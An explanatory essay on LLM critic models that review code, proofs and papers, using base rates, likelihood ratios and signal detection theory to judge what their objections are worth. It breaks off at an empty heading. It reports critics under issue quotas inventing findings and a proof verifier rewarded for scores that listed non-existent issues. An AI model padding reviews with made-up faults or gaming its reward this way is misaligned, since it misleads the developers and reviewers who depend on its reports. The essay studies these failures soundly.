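# Adversarial critic models: whether their review is independent, and what their objections are worth as evidence

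## What critic models are and what is claimed for them

A critic model is a language model that receives finished work and reports what is wrong with it. The work can be a computer program, a scientific manuscript, a proof or a plan. Its author can be a person, another language model, or the same model in an earlier conversation. Software companies, conference organisers and mathematicians began using critic models in 2025 and 2026.

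Suppose a shop wants the average of its customers' ratings. One model, the author model, writes a function that adds up the ratings and divides by how many there are. A second model, the critic, receives the function and an instruction to find what is wrong with it. It returns three objections, each a specific flaw that it asserts: the function crashes on an empty list, it accepts ratings outside the range of one to five, and its name is too short. The critic may also give a verdict, an overall decision to accept or reject the work. A programmer can then run the function on an empty list, see it crash, fix it, and ignore the remark about the name. Or a program can send all three objections straight back to the author model, which rewrites the function until the critic reports no more flaws.

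An instructed critic is a model whose user has told it to find flaws. A user could instead ask neutrally whether the function is sound, and much of the trouble with critics comes from the difference between these two requests.

### From research aid to standard equipment

Critic models began as help for human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI worried that people giving feedback to train a model cannot rate answers they cannot check, and that the model might learn to produce answers that merely look good. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, so they trained models to point out flaws. The main task was summarising one aspect of a text. Labelers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. When human writers had made a summary misleading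 on purpose, assisted labelers caught the intended flaw 50% more often.

Saunders and colleagues trained their models on separate tasks that later tools often combine. The models were trained to judge whether an answer contained any flaw, which the team called critiqueability, to write a critique, and to judge whether a given critique was valid and helpful. On the writing task they "forced" a critique even when the answer was perfect. That did little harm in their design, because they could use the critiqueability score to decide whether to ask for a critique and the helpfulness score to filter out bad ones.

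OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT, and coding tools then began to include critics. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, announced a critic inside Jules, Google's coding agent, that reviews every proposed change before Jules finishes a task. Jules revises in response, and the critic can look again and keep flagging problems until it finds no more. A model now reads the objections, and a person sees the code only after the exchange is over, although Korevec and colleagues still advise users to review it carefully.

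In April 2026 GitHub launched Rubber Duck, a critic for its command-line coding agent. GitHub argued that a model reviewing its own work is still limited by the blind spots of its training, so the critic should come from a different developer. When the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, the critic ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A month later GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT.

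Something similar happened in scientific review, on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, for less than a dollar a paper. In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at spotting technical errors, but also more likely to overemphasize minor issues.

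Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Developers also use critics to train models that write proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the issues in a proof and score it, then used those scores as the reward for a model learning to write proofs.

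### What users tell critics to do

UW-Madison DSI's *Guide* to adversarial code review, a course guide, has students paste in a prompt that gives the critic the specification and the code change, tells it to "Be skeptical", and ends by asking it to "Favor false positives over false negatives." The stated reason is that the reviewer would rather investigate a groundless concern than miss a real problem. That is a sensible trade when investigating a concern takes little effort, and the guide assigns this work to the students, who must mark each finding valid or false and give evidence for the decision. UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a lecture, teaches a comparable arrangement, in which the reviewer's brief "asks for findings, not praise" and the author model must answer every finding.

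BMAD, an open-source collection of workflows for coding agents, requires the reviewing model to find problems. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review* says that ordinary reviewers skim, see nothing alarming and approve, and that requiring them to find problems breaks this habit. It also warns that a model with such instructions "will find problems - even when they don't exist", so users should expect nitpicks, misunderstandings and invented problems, and decide for themselves what is real.

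BMAD's documentation and its prompt differ in how strictly they require the critic to report issues. The documentation has the rule "You must find issues" but allows an exception. A report with zero findings triggers a halt, after which the critic must analyse the work again or explain why it found nothing. The prompt is stricter. In the copy at Open Skill Index's *BMAD-METHOD bmad-review-adversarial-general*, the critic plays a "cynical, jaded reviewer", is told that a "clueless weasel" submitted the work, and must find at least ten issues. Zero findings is "suspicious" and also triggers a halt.

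BMAD's own users and developers reported problems with requiring critics to find faults. An earlier workflow required three to ten issues per review and responded to a shorter list with "NOT LOOKING HARD ENOUGH". In *BMAD code-review workflow needs findings validation step*, GitHub user alexeyv complained of a finding that existed only to fill the quota. The critic had objected that a list of changed files left out a status-tracking file, which every step of the workflow modifies anyway. In early 2026 the developers removed the zero-findings halt from another critic, which looks for unhandled edge cases. They explained in the release notes, at NewReleases' *github bmad-code-org/BMAD-METHOD v6.0.4*, that the halt was "pressuring the LLM to hallucinate findings". Later instructions, reproduced in Tessl's *bmad-review*, tell critics to "never pad to look thorough" and accept an empty result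 from most of them, though the adversarial critic must still treat one as suspicious.

Commercial tools have mostly chosen the other policy. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic leaves out style and naming, and says so when it has found no issues. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent Claude Code warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound", and that acting on all of them leaves the code with needless layers and tests for cases that cannot happen. It recommends telling the reviewer to flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. This warning matters more when the author model acts on the report unsupervised, because no person is there to dismiss a false positive, as a student in Wisconsin can.

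### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Judging a critic requires knowing how it treats sound work as well as flawed work. In a hypothetical example, a critic accepts or rejects each of 1,000 functions, 200 of which contain a bug.

| | Critic rejects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function is flawed | 160 (hits) | 40 (misses) | 200 |
| Function is sound | 240 (false alarms) | 560 (correct acceptances) | 800 |
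| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of works that are flawed before any review, here 200 of 1,000 functions, or 20%. The hit rate is the share of flawed works that the critic rejects, 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound works that it rejects, 240 of 800, or 30%. Precision is the share of its rejections that are right, 160 of 400, or 40%. Despite the critic's 80% hit rate, most of its rejections are wrong because sound functions outnumber flawed ones four to one.

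Hit rate and false-alarm rate describe the critic. Precision also depends on the pile of work it happens to receive. If only 6% of the functions had bugs and the critic behaved exactly as before, it would produce 48 hits and 282 false alarms, and precision would drop to about 15%. (The ratio of the two rates is the likelihood ratio, which the next section takes up.)

Outside invented examples, the base rate of flaws is hard to determine, partly because it depends on what counts as a flaw. Gehrunger published figures on counterexamples found to the claims of 656 mathematics papers posted on arXiv, a public repository, before August 2026. In 5.95% of the papers the counterexample was major, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Including errors with a simple repair raises the share to about 36%, and including statements whose intent was clear but whose literal wording left a gap raises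 it to about 64%. A critic that objects to two papers in three may therefore be objecting far too often or about as often as it should, depending on which of these count as flaws. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026 the major share was 1.46%, but that is only two papers, so the evidence for the apparent improvement is weak.

Precision can also be measured over single objections, where it can differ from precision over verdicts. The critic that rejected the ratings function was right to reject it, since the function crashes on an empty list, but one of its three objections was a quibble about a name.

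Published evaluations often report how many errors a critic model catches but not how often it raises false alarms. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. Their system identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt that asked for a review. Every paper in the test contained a planted error, so the result does not include a false-alarm rate.

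"False positive" also has two opposite meanings in this literature. The Wisconsin students use it for an objection to something that was fine, while Shao and colleagues use it for a model declaring a wrong proof valid, which is a miss in the table above.

### Useful, evidential, independent

Two papers dated 22 October 2026 seem to disagree about whether models can review journal articles. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles that leading journals had published. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection, ranging from 17.5% for the mildest model to 100% for the harshest. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each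 article, the models detected it between 17% and 60.5% of the time.

Both results can be true. King and Worthington compared reviews with other reviews, and a review can give good advice whatever its final recommendation. Hamroun's figures concern the recommendation. If a model recommends major revision for every published article, an editor learns nothing when it recommends major revision for the next one. Publication does not guarantee that an article is sound, and a reviewer may ask for major revision for reasons other than error, so 75.6% is only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. It is harder to explain the differences between models this way, since all four read the same articles.

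There are three questions to ask about a critic, and it can do well on one and badly on another. The first is whether its objections are useful, meaning that someone who works through them ends up with better work for a reasonable effort. The second is whether the fact that it objects is evidence, meaning that someone who has checked nothing should now think the work more likely to be flawed. The third is whether its opinion is independent, meaning that it makes mistakes on different items from the author model.

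A critic told to find ten issues can be useful, but the fact that it lists ten is not evidence of a fault, because it will do so whether or not the code is faulty. If a programmer gives it the ratings function, one of the ten will probably be the crash on an empty list, which takes half a minute to confirm. If the programmer fixes the crash and resubmits the function, the critic will list ten more issues. In the terms of the table, a critic that rejects everything has a hit rate of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate.

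The verifier that Shao and colleagues first trained had the opposite failure. Human experts had scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its own score came to theirs. The reward didn't depend on whether the issues it listed were real, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score while "hallucinating non-existent issues". Its score would still be good evidence that the proof was flawed, but the objections would be useless for fixing it. Shao and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether the listed issues existed and justified the score, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by that second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same.

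A critic's independence is also separate from its quality. A coin toss is independent of the author model but worthless as a review, and a good critic may still share the author's mistakes. Suppose the shop records a zero when a customer leaves no rating, and the author model averages the zeros in with the rest. A second copy of that model might catch the empty-list crash but miss the zeros for the same reason the author did, so its approval of the averaging would add very little evidence.

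Tool makers use the word "independent" for two different precautions. Anthropic means a reviewer that starts in a fresh context, without the reasoning that produced the change. GitHub means a reviewer that is a different model, and promises "two independent perspectives". *QED* (2026) describes a proof-writing system that first relied on a fresh context. One model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, but it still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. The paper doesn't report how often.

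GitHub reported that on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult real-world coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. This is decent evidence that the critic was useful, but much weaker evidence that its review was independent, because GitHub reported no run in which a second Claude model did the reviewing.

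## When an objection is evidence of a flaw

GitHub's critic helped a coding agent solve more problems, but an objection from a useful critic can still be weak evidence of a flaw. Suppose a developer receives a rejection minutes before a release and has no time to check the objections. How much less she should trust the code depends on how often this critic rejects flawed code and how often it rejects sound code.

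### The odds rule

Let F stand for "the work is flawed", S for "the work is sound" and R for the critic's report, for instance a rejection. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, gives the chance of a flaw once the report is in:

P(F | R) = P(F) × P(R | F) / P(R)

Here P(F) is the base rate, P(R | F) is the probability of this report on flawed work, and P(R) is the probability of this report on any work at all. The chance that the work is sound has the same form:

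P(S | R) = P(S) × P(R | S) / P(R)

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(R):

P(F | R) / P(S | R) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(R | F) / P(R | S)]

The odds of a flaw are the probability of a flaw divided by the probability of no flaw, so a base rate of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. In the equation, the odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the report is on flawed work as on sound work. For a rejection, the likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

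The critic in the earlier table of 1,000 functions had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, which gives a ratio of 2.67. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 2.67 gives odds of 0.67, or a 40% chance of a flaw, which matches the precision found by counting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that a report is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. An objection with a likelihood ratio of 1 therefore leaves the odds of a flaw unchanged. The entry also separates a person's total evidence from the increment that one new item adds. A critic's precision reflects the total, including the base rate of flaws, while the likelihood ratio measures the increment. Two developers who disagree about the base rate can still agree on the critic's likelihood ratio. If one starts with a 10% probability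 of a flaw and the other with 50%, an objection with a ratio of 7 raises their estimates to 44% and 88%.

### What an objection and a silence are worth

Suppose two reviewers check a set of functions, 20% of which have a bug. The neutral reviewer, asked only whether the code is sound, rejects 70% of the flawed functions and 10% of the sound ones. The other, instructed to criticize the code, rejects 98% of the flawed functions and 90% of the sound ones. A 90% false-alarm rate is high but plausible. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that one model rejected up to 96% of correct recommendations, though two others never rejected more than 37%.

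When the neutral reviewer objects, the likelihood ratio is 70/10, or 7. This raises the odds of a bug from 0.25 to 1.75, and the chance of one from 20% to about 64%. When the instructed critic objects, the ratio is 98/90, or about 1.09, and the chance of a bug rises from 20% to about 21%. The instructed critic misses very few bugs, but the developer with no time to check learns almost nothing from its rejection.

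A report with no objections also has a likelihood ratio. The neutral reviewer raises no objection to 30% of flawed functions and 90% of sound ones, a ratio of one third, which lowers the chance of a bug to about 8%. For the instructed critic, the figures are 2% and 10%, a ratio of one fifth, which lowers the chance to about 5%.

| | Neutral reviewer | Instructed critic |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an objection | 7 | 1.09 |
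| Chance of a bug after an objection | 64% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a bug after silence | 8% | 5% |
| Share of all functions that get silence | 78% | 8.4% |

The instructed critic's review is informative mostly when it raises no objection, which is rare. Out of 1,000 functions, it objects to 916, of which 196 have a bug, and raises no objection to 84, of which 4 have a bug. The chance of a bug, averaged over the critic's possible reports and weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the initial 20%, so a report that occurs 92% of the time cannot move it far. A developer who would delay a release only if a bug were more likely than not would never delay it because of the instructed critic's objection alone. A developer who would release only if the chance of a bug were below 6% could rely on the instructed critic's silence, but not on the neutral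 reviewer's.

The value of a critic's silence as evidence is hard to measure because it depends on small rates. If the instructed critic missed 5% of bugs instead of 2%, the chance of a bug after it raised no objection would be 11% instead of 5%. On a test set of 100 flawed functions, the expected number of misses would be five instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A quota like BMAD's ten issues pushes the rates of objection to flawed work and to sound work both towards 100%. The likelihood ratio of an objection then approaches 1, and reviews without objections, which might have been informative, almost never occur.

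### Counting objections

Perhaps the developer could look at the number of objections instead. If the critic raised many objections to flawed functions and only a few to sound ones, eight objections would suggest a flaw, even if the critic always found something to object to.

But sound work also attracts many objections. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one reviewing system raised 106 flags on 15 papers with no planted errors, about seven per paper, and the judges found only 2.8% of the flags clearly false. Most of the flags may have been fair comments on papers with nothing seriously wrong.

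Suppose the number of objections follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate events, with an average of 6 for flawed functions and 5 for sound ones. The probability of exactly k objections when the average is m is m^k × e^(−m) / k!, where e is about 2.718. In the likelihood ratio the k! cancels:

ratio for k objections = (6/5)^k × e^(−1)

For eight objections, the ratio is 4.30 × 0.37, or about 1.6, which raises the chance of a bug from 20% to 28%. Five objections give a ratio of 0.92, which very slightly lowers the chance of a bug. The developer would need 17 objections to have stronger evidence of a bug than a single rejection from the neutral reviewer, and only about one flawed function in 6,000 would receive that many.

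Multiplying together a ratio of 6/5 for each of the eight objections gives 4.3, which overstates the evidence because it omits the factor of 0.37 that accounts for the objections the critic did not make. Real counts are probably even less informative, because a long function gives a critic more to complain about whether or not it has a bug.

### The argument and three replies

The case against taking a critic's word can be set out in three steps.

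1. An instructed critic objects to sound work at nearly the same rate as to flawed work.
2. A report is evidence of a flaw only to the extent that it is likelier on flawed work than on sound work.
3. So the bare fact that an instructed critic objected is almost no evidence of a flaw.

Step 2 states the odds rule in words. Step 1 is a factual claim about a particular critic, and the instruction alone does not make it true. If a critic can object only by submitting a test that makes the program fail, it may reject few sound programs however hard it searches. An instruction to object is therefore not a sufficient reason to ignore a critic, and its user needs to know how it behaves on sound work. The argument's conclusion also applies only to a developer who sees just a red mark on a dashboard, and most critics supply more than that.

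If an objection can be checked, the critic's motive for raising it doesn't affect whether it is right. Suppose the critic objects that a function crashes on an empty list, and the developer runs it and sees the crash. A sound function could not have crashed, so the crash has an infinite likelihood ratio in favor of a bug, and the critic's habits no longer matter. Objections that can be checked this way are the main reason to use instructed critics. But the evidence is now the crash rather than the objection, and the developer had to take time to get it.

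How worthwhile that trade is depends on how long each report takes to check. Of 1,000 functions, the neutral reviewer sends back 220, of which 140 have a bug. The instructed critic sends back 916, of which 196 have a bug. Using the instructed critic instead therefore catches 56 more bugs but adds 696 reports to investigate, or about 12 per extra bug. At half a minute a report, that is six minutes per extra bug, which most developers would gladly spend. If the work were a mathematical proof and each report took a day to settle, it would be more than two working weeks.

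A developer also learns something when the critic's objections turn out to be wrong. Suppose that when a function has a bug, the critic's list includes that bug 80% of the time. A developer who checks the whole list will then find no real bug on it for 20% of flawed functions and all sound ones. That result has a likelihood ratio of one fifth and lowers the chance of a bug to about 5%, the same as if the instructed critic had raised no objections.

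Another reply is that even if the critic always objects, its best objection to flawed work may be stronger than its best objection to sound work. A reader could then learn from the content of the report without testing it. Suppose the developer judges whether the strongest objection on each list looks serious, and it does for 60% of flawed functions and 15% of sound ones. A serious-looking objection is then four times as likely for a flawed function as for a sound one, and it raises the chance of a bug from 20% to 50%. A list of trivia lowers the chance to about 11%. Because the critic objects in both cases, all of this information comes from the quality of the objections.

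This works only if invented objections look weaker to the reader than real ones. A language model can describe an imaginary flaw as fluently as a real one, and asking for more objections gives it more chances to invent a convincing one. If each groundless objection has an independent 5% chance of looking serious, a list of ten such objections will contain at least one that looks serious about 40% of the time.

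The last reply is statistical: a reader who knows a critic's error rates can correct for them. For large collections of work this is sound. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) has people label a small set of outputs, runs the judging model on the same set, and counts how often it flags real failures and how often it flags correct outputs. If a share α of the work is flawed, the share that the judge should flag is

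false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × α

When 20% of the functions are flawed, the instructed critic's expected rejection rate is 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.20, or 91.6%. An auditor who observes that rate can solve for the 20%, but this requires dividing by 0.08, which magnifies any error in the rate. With 1,000 functions, chance typically shifts the rejection rate by about 0.9 percentage points, which shifts the estimated share of flawed functions by about 11 points. For the neutral reviewer, the corresponding error is about 2 points.

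The error rates are also uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires only upper and lower bounds on them, then finds the failure rate that best fits both the human labels and the judge's labels. With an instructed critic, even tight bounds can leave the failure rate very uncertain. If the critic's false-alarm rate is between 88% and 91%, a 91.6% rejection rate could mean that anywhere from 9% to 36% of the functions have bugs. The method also assumes that the same model produced the labelled and unlabelled work, so changing the author model would require new labels.

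None of this makes a single rejection minutes before a release more informative. The 21% answer was already based on the critic's rejection rates of 98% for flawed functions and 90% for sound ones. The developer can use the correction to decide how far to discount the objection, but not to get information that the critic never had or never passed on.

### Calibration, discrimination and honesty

People sometimes ask for a "better calibrated" critic when they mean one that objects less, tells good work from bad, or doesn't make things up. A critic can have any one of these properties without the others.

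A critic is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the functions to which it gives a 70% chance of a bug, 70% should have one. A calibrated critic can still be useless. If 20% of the functions have a bug, a critic that gives every function a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which functions have bugs.

Calibration also depends on how common bugs are in the code under review. Suppose the neutral reviewer learns to attach 64% confidence to its rejections, which is right when 20% of functions have bugs. If it moves to a team where only 6% of functions have bugs, about 31% of its rejections will be right. Its stated confidence will be about twice the true rate, although it examines code exactly as it did before.

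Discrimination is the ability to tell flawed work from sound work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates it from readiness to object. Imagine that the critic registers some amount of apparent trouble in each function. Functions with bugs register more on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the critic rejects whatever lies above its threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a negative c means that the critic rejects readily. Both follow from the two error rates:

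d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In this invented example, the neutral reviewer has a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38, while the instructed critic has a d′ of 0.77 and a c of −1.67. The critic is therefore worse at telling the two kinds of function apart and much more inclined to reject.

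A critic's objections can lose most of their value as evidence if it lowers its threshold for objecting, even if it discriminates just as well as before. If the neutral reviewer kept its d′ of 1.81 but lowered its threshold until it caught 98% of bugs, it would reject about 60% of sound functions. An objection would then raise the chance of a bug to only 29%, though the chance would fall to about 1% if the reviewer didn't object. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a similar change in several models, which became much more likely to reject correct work with little or no drop in d′.

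Limiting a critic to yes or no also wastes some of its skill. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it prints one, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that the printed answer discards most of the ranking in those probabilities. A critic can answer "yes" for both a function with a 60% probability of "yes" and one with a 99% probability, although the first deserves a second look far more.

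Developers can use a model's uncertainty even if it isn't calibrated. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled examples to choose a cut-off, and the judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below that cut-off. With high confidence, the error rate among those verdicts then stays within a limit that the user sets. This guarantee is less useful when a judge could meet the limit without finding any bugs. For example, if 20% of the functions under review have bugs and the user tolerates a 20% error rate, a judge that accepts every function meets the limit.

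A critic is honest if its report matches what it found. An honest critic that mentions every slight doubt may object to 90% of sound functions, which makes its objections weak evidence. The reverse can also happen. The DeepSeek verifier's scores could separate sound work from flawed work well even when its stated reasons were false.

### Evidence from a one-sided reporter

Economists and others have worked out when a reader can learn from one-sided reports, such as those given by lawyers, salespeople and lobbyists. These results depend on assumptions that a critic model only partly meets.

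Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on reasoning from selected facts, describes a biased coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and then announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

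The chance that the coin favours heads depends heavily on the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to report. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results, the chance is 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the chance is 6%. If the speaker names three heads whenever there are at least three, the chance is 59%. A critic told to list three flaws resembles this last speaker, whose statements may all be true but together are only weak evidence about the coin.

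In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky considered how a listener's estimate should change while a hired arguer is talking. It should rise with each point, because the arguer had at least that many, and drop when the arguer stops, because there are no more. In the Poisson example, a developer who has just seen the critic print its eighth objection, and doesn't know whether more will follow, should put the chance of a bug at 32%. If the list ends there, the chance drops to 28%. A commenter called "g" added that weak opening points are a bad sign even before the end, since people usually lead with their best. Language models may not order their lists that way, so a weak first objection from a critic model is less informative.

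If an arguer's conclusion was fixed in advance, it carries no information about whether it is true. In *The Bottom Line*, a companion essay, the hired arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which client paid more. Similarly, if a prompt guarantees that a critic will reject the work, the rejection is evidence only about the prompt. But Yudkowsky also warns against using this reasoning to dismiss every unwelcome argument, because a true fact remains evidence even when an arguer has selected it.

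In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied interested parties who report to a decision maker and can withhold facts but not falsify them. A decision maker who understands the subject and knows what the reporter wants may need only one reporter, even a biased one. Suppose a critic's objective is to get every function rejected, and it can prove any bug it finds. It will show a bug whenever it has one, so a reader who knows this can treat silence as a sign that it found none. If the reader is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition between reporters can help, provided that their interests are sufficiently opposed.

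The user of a critic model usually knows what the critic is trying to do, having written the prompt. The investor in *Strategic Argumentation* is worse off, unable to tell whether a financial adviser is honest or is earning a commission. But the user seldom knows how much the critic saw. If the critic raises no objection to a function, the function may be sound, or the critic may never have considered an empty list. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, showed that when readers are unsure what a reporter knows, the reporter no longer discloses everything. A critic's silence therefore has to be interpreted using a measured miss rate, not taken as proof that there was no flaw.

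The larger problem is that a critic can invent facts, such as a crash that never occurred. Milgrom and Roberts's model fits such a critic poorly because it assumes a salesperson who may omit facts but not invent them. An objection in prose does not meet that condition until somebody checks it.

There is also an economic argument, based on effort, for deliberately appointing one-sided reporters. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one investigator who looks into both sides of a question with two advocates who take a side each. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or change nothing. The decision maker cannot observe how hard anyone searched, so pay has to depend on the decision. If one investigator finds a good reason for A and an equally good one for B, the reasons cancel out and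 the decision maker changes nothing, just as if the investigator had found nothing.

Suppose each search succeeds 40% of the time and the investigator earns a fee only when the decision maker adopts one of the policies. Searching one side earns the fee 40% of the time. Searching both earns it 48% of the time, which is how often exactly one search succeeds. The second search takes as much effort as the first but raises the chance of a fee by only eight percentage points. If each side instead has its own advocate, who earns a fee only if that side wins, searching raises an advocate's chance of a fee from zero to 24%. Each advocate therefore has a much stronger reason to search than the single investigator had to search the second side.

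BMAD makes a similar complaint about reviewers who skim. But a language model does not earn a fee or begrudge the work, and the nearest equivalents are its rewards in training and the computation its user allows. The economic model also assumes that agents "cannot forge or conceal information", as Beniers and colleagues put it. Its advocates are paid only if their evidence changes the decision, whereas a quota of ten issues rewards the critic for objecting whether or not it has found any evidence.

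Even without forgery, a reporter who searches harder may also hold more back. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) studied advisers who want the same thing as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. In their model, advisers who disagree more search harder but pass on less of what they find. They still found it best to pick an adviser with some difference of opinion. An instructed critic could similarly run twenty tests, see nineteen pass and report only the failure. The failure would be real, but a developer deciding how far to trust the rest of the code would also want to know about the nineteen passes.

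An opposing advocate could supply the arguments against an objection. Courts rely on opposing advocates, and Yudkowsky judged two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. An author model that rewrites its code after every objection does not fill this role, because it never argues that the objection was wrong. Debate between models does provide an opponent, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that judges who wrongly accepted an answer had often run only the test cases that the debaters gave them.

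The no-forgery assumption is closest to true when the critic must attach a test to its objection and the developer runs it. The critic can still leave things out, but it can't invent a crash. It can also write a test for something nobody asked for, such as an error message when a rating is above five, and the developer must then decide whether the specification required that message.

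## What an instruction to find flaws changes

In the invented example, the instructed critic was worse than the neutral reviewer at telling flawed code from sound code, and it objected more readily. A real instruction to find flaws might instead make a model search harder and tell the two apart more reliably, as the people who write such prompts hope. Or it might only make the model readier to object, without changing how well it tells them apart.

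An instruction that helps a critic tell flawed work from sound work raises its discrimination, d′. If the instruction only makes the critic readier to object, it lowers the threshold, c, and leaves d′ unchanged, so hits and false alarms rise together. Hits rise in both cases, so a test that uses only flawed work can't distinguish them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only hits "rewards suspicion". It recommends mixing true but surprising statements in with the errors.

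### Verifying code and identifying violations

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight language models 435 C and C++ functions with a known security vulnerability and 435 benign counterparts. In one prompt, they told the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines". In another, they told it to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". With both prompts, the model received the same code and had to state whether the function was vulnerable and give a reason of no more than ten words.

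All eight models rejected more functions when the prompt asked for violations. On average, the hit rate rose by 19.6 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 18.3. The table shows the "verify" figure before each arrow and the "identify" figure after it.

| Model | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 82.7 → 94.2 | 79.5 → 93.3 | 0.12 → 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5 → 92.4 | 68.4 → 91.7 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
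| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2 → 96.7 | 86.6 → 94.2 | 0.24 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 45.1 → 75.5 | 44.4 → 74.8 | 0.02 → 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 42.9 → 64.9 | 44.6 → 64.3 | −0.04 → 0.02 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 38.4 → 68.1 | 38.4 → 64.1 | 0.00 → 0.11 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 81.8 → 96.8 | 88.5 → 99.1 | −0.29 → −0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 66.2 → 92.2 | 81.0 → 96.3 | −0.46 → −0.37 |

For GPT 5.2 under "verify", z(0.827) is 0.94 and z(0.795) is 0.82, so d′, their difference, is 0.12, and c, half their sum with the sign reversed, is −0.88. Under "identify" the two z values are 1.57 and 1.50, so d′ is 0.07 and c is −1.54. The threshold, c, moved a long way, but the 0.05 change in d′ is too small to mean anything, because with 435 functions of each kind chance alone shifts d′ by about 0.1.

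Shahriar and colleagues also ran a neutral prompt, which asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Compared with that prompt, "verify" lowered the average hit rate by 3.5 points and "identify" raised it by 16.1. Switching from the neutral prompt to "identify" raised hits more than false alarms in only one model, LLaMA 3.3, and the margin was 1.2 points.

The two requests are different tasks, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge. A potential violation of a guideline is not always a vulnerability, so a model might reasonably answer them differently. Their second comparison avoids this problem by giving every model the neutral request, preceded by one sentence about either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability. GPT 5.2 flagged 69.1% of the vulnerable functions and 67.1% of the benign ones after the sentence about delays, and 90.5% and 88.7% after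 the sentence about damage. Averaged over the models, the sentence about delays cut the hit rate by 25 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the sentence about damage barely changed it. With the neutral prompt, the models were apparently already behaving as if a missed vulnerability were the main thing to avoid.

The same experiment shows how a test without sound code can mislead. Shahriar and colleagues also used Java and Python functions, all of them vulnerable. On the Java functions, "identify" raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's hit rate from 52.5% to 80.3%. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that one change of wording had made Claude a much better reviewer.

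### Critics that could not tell the difference

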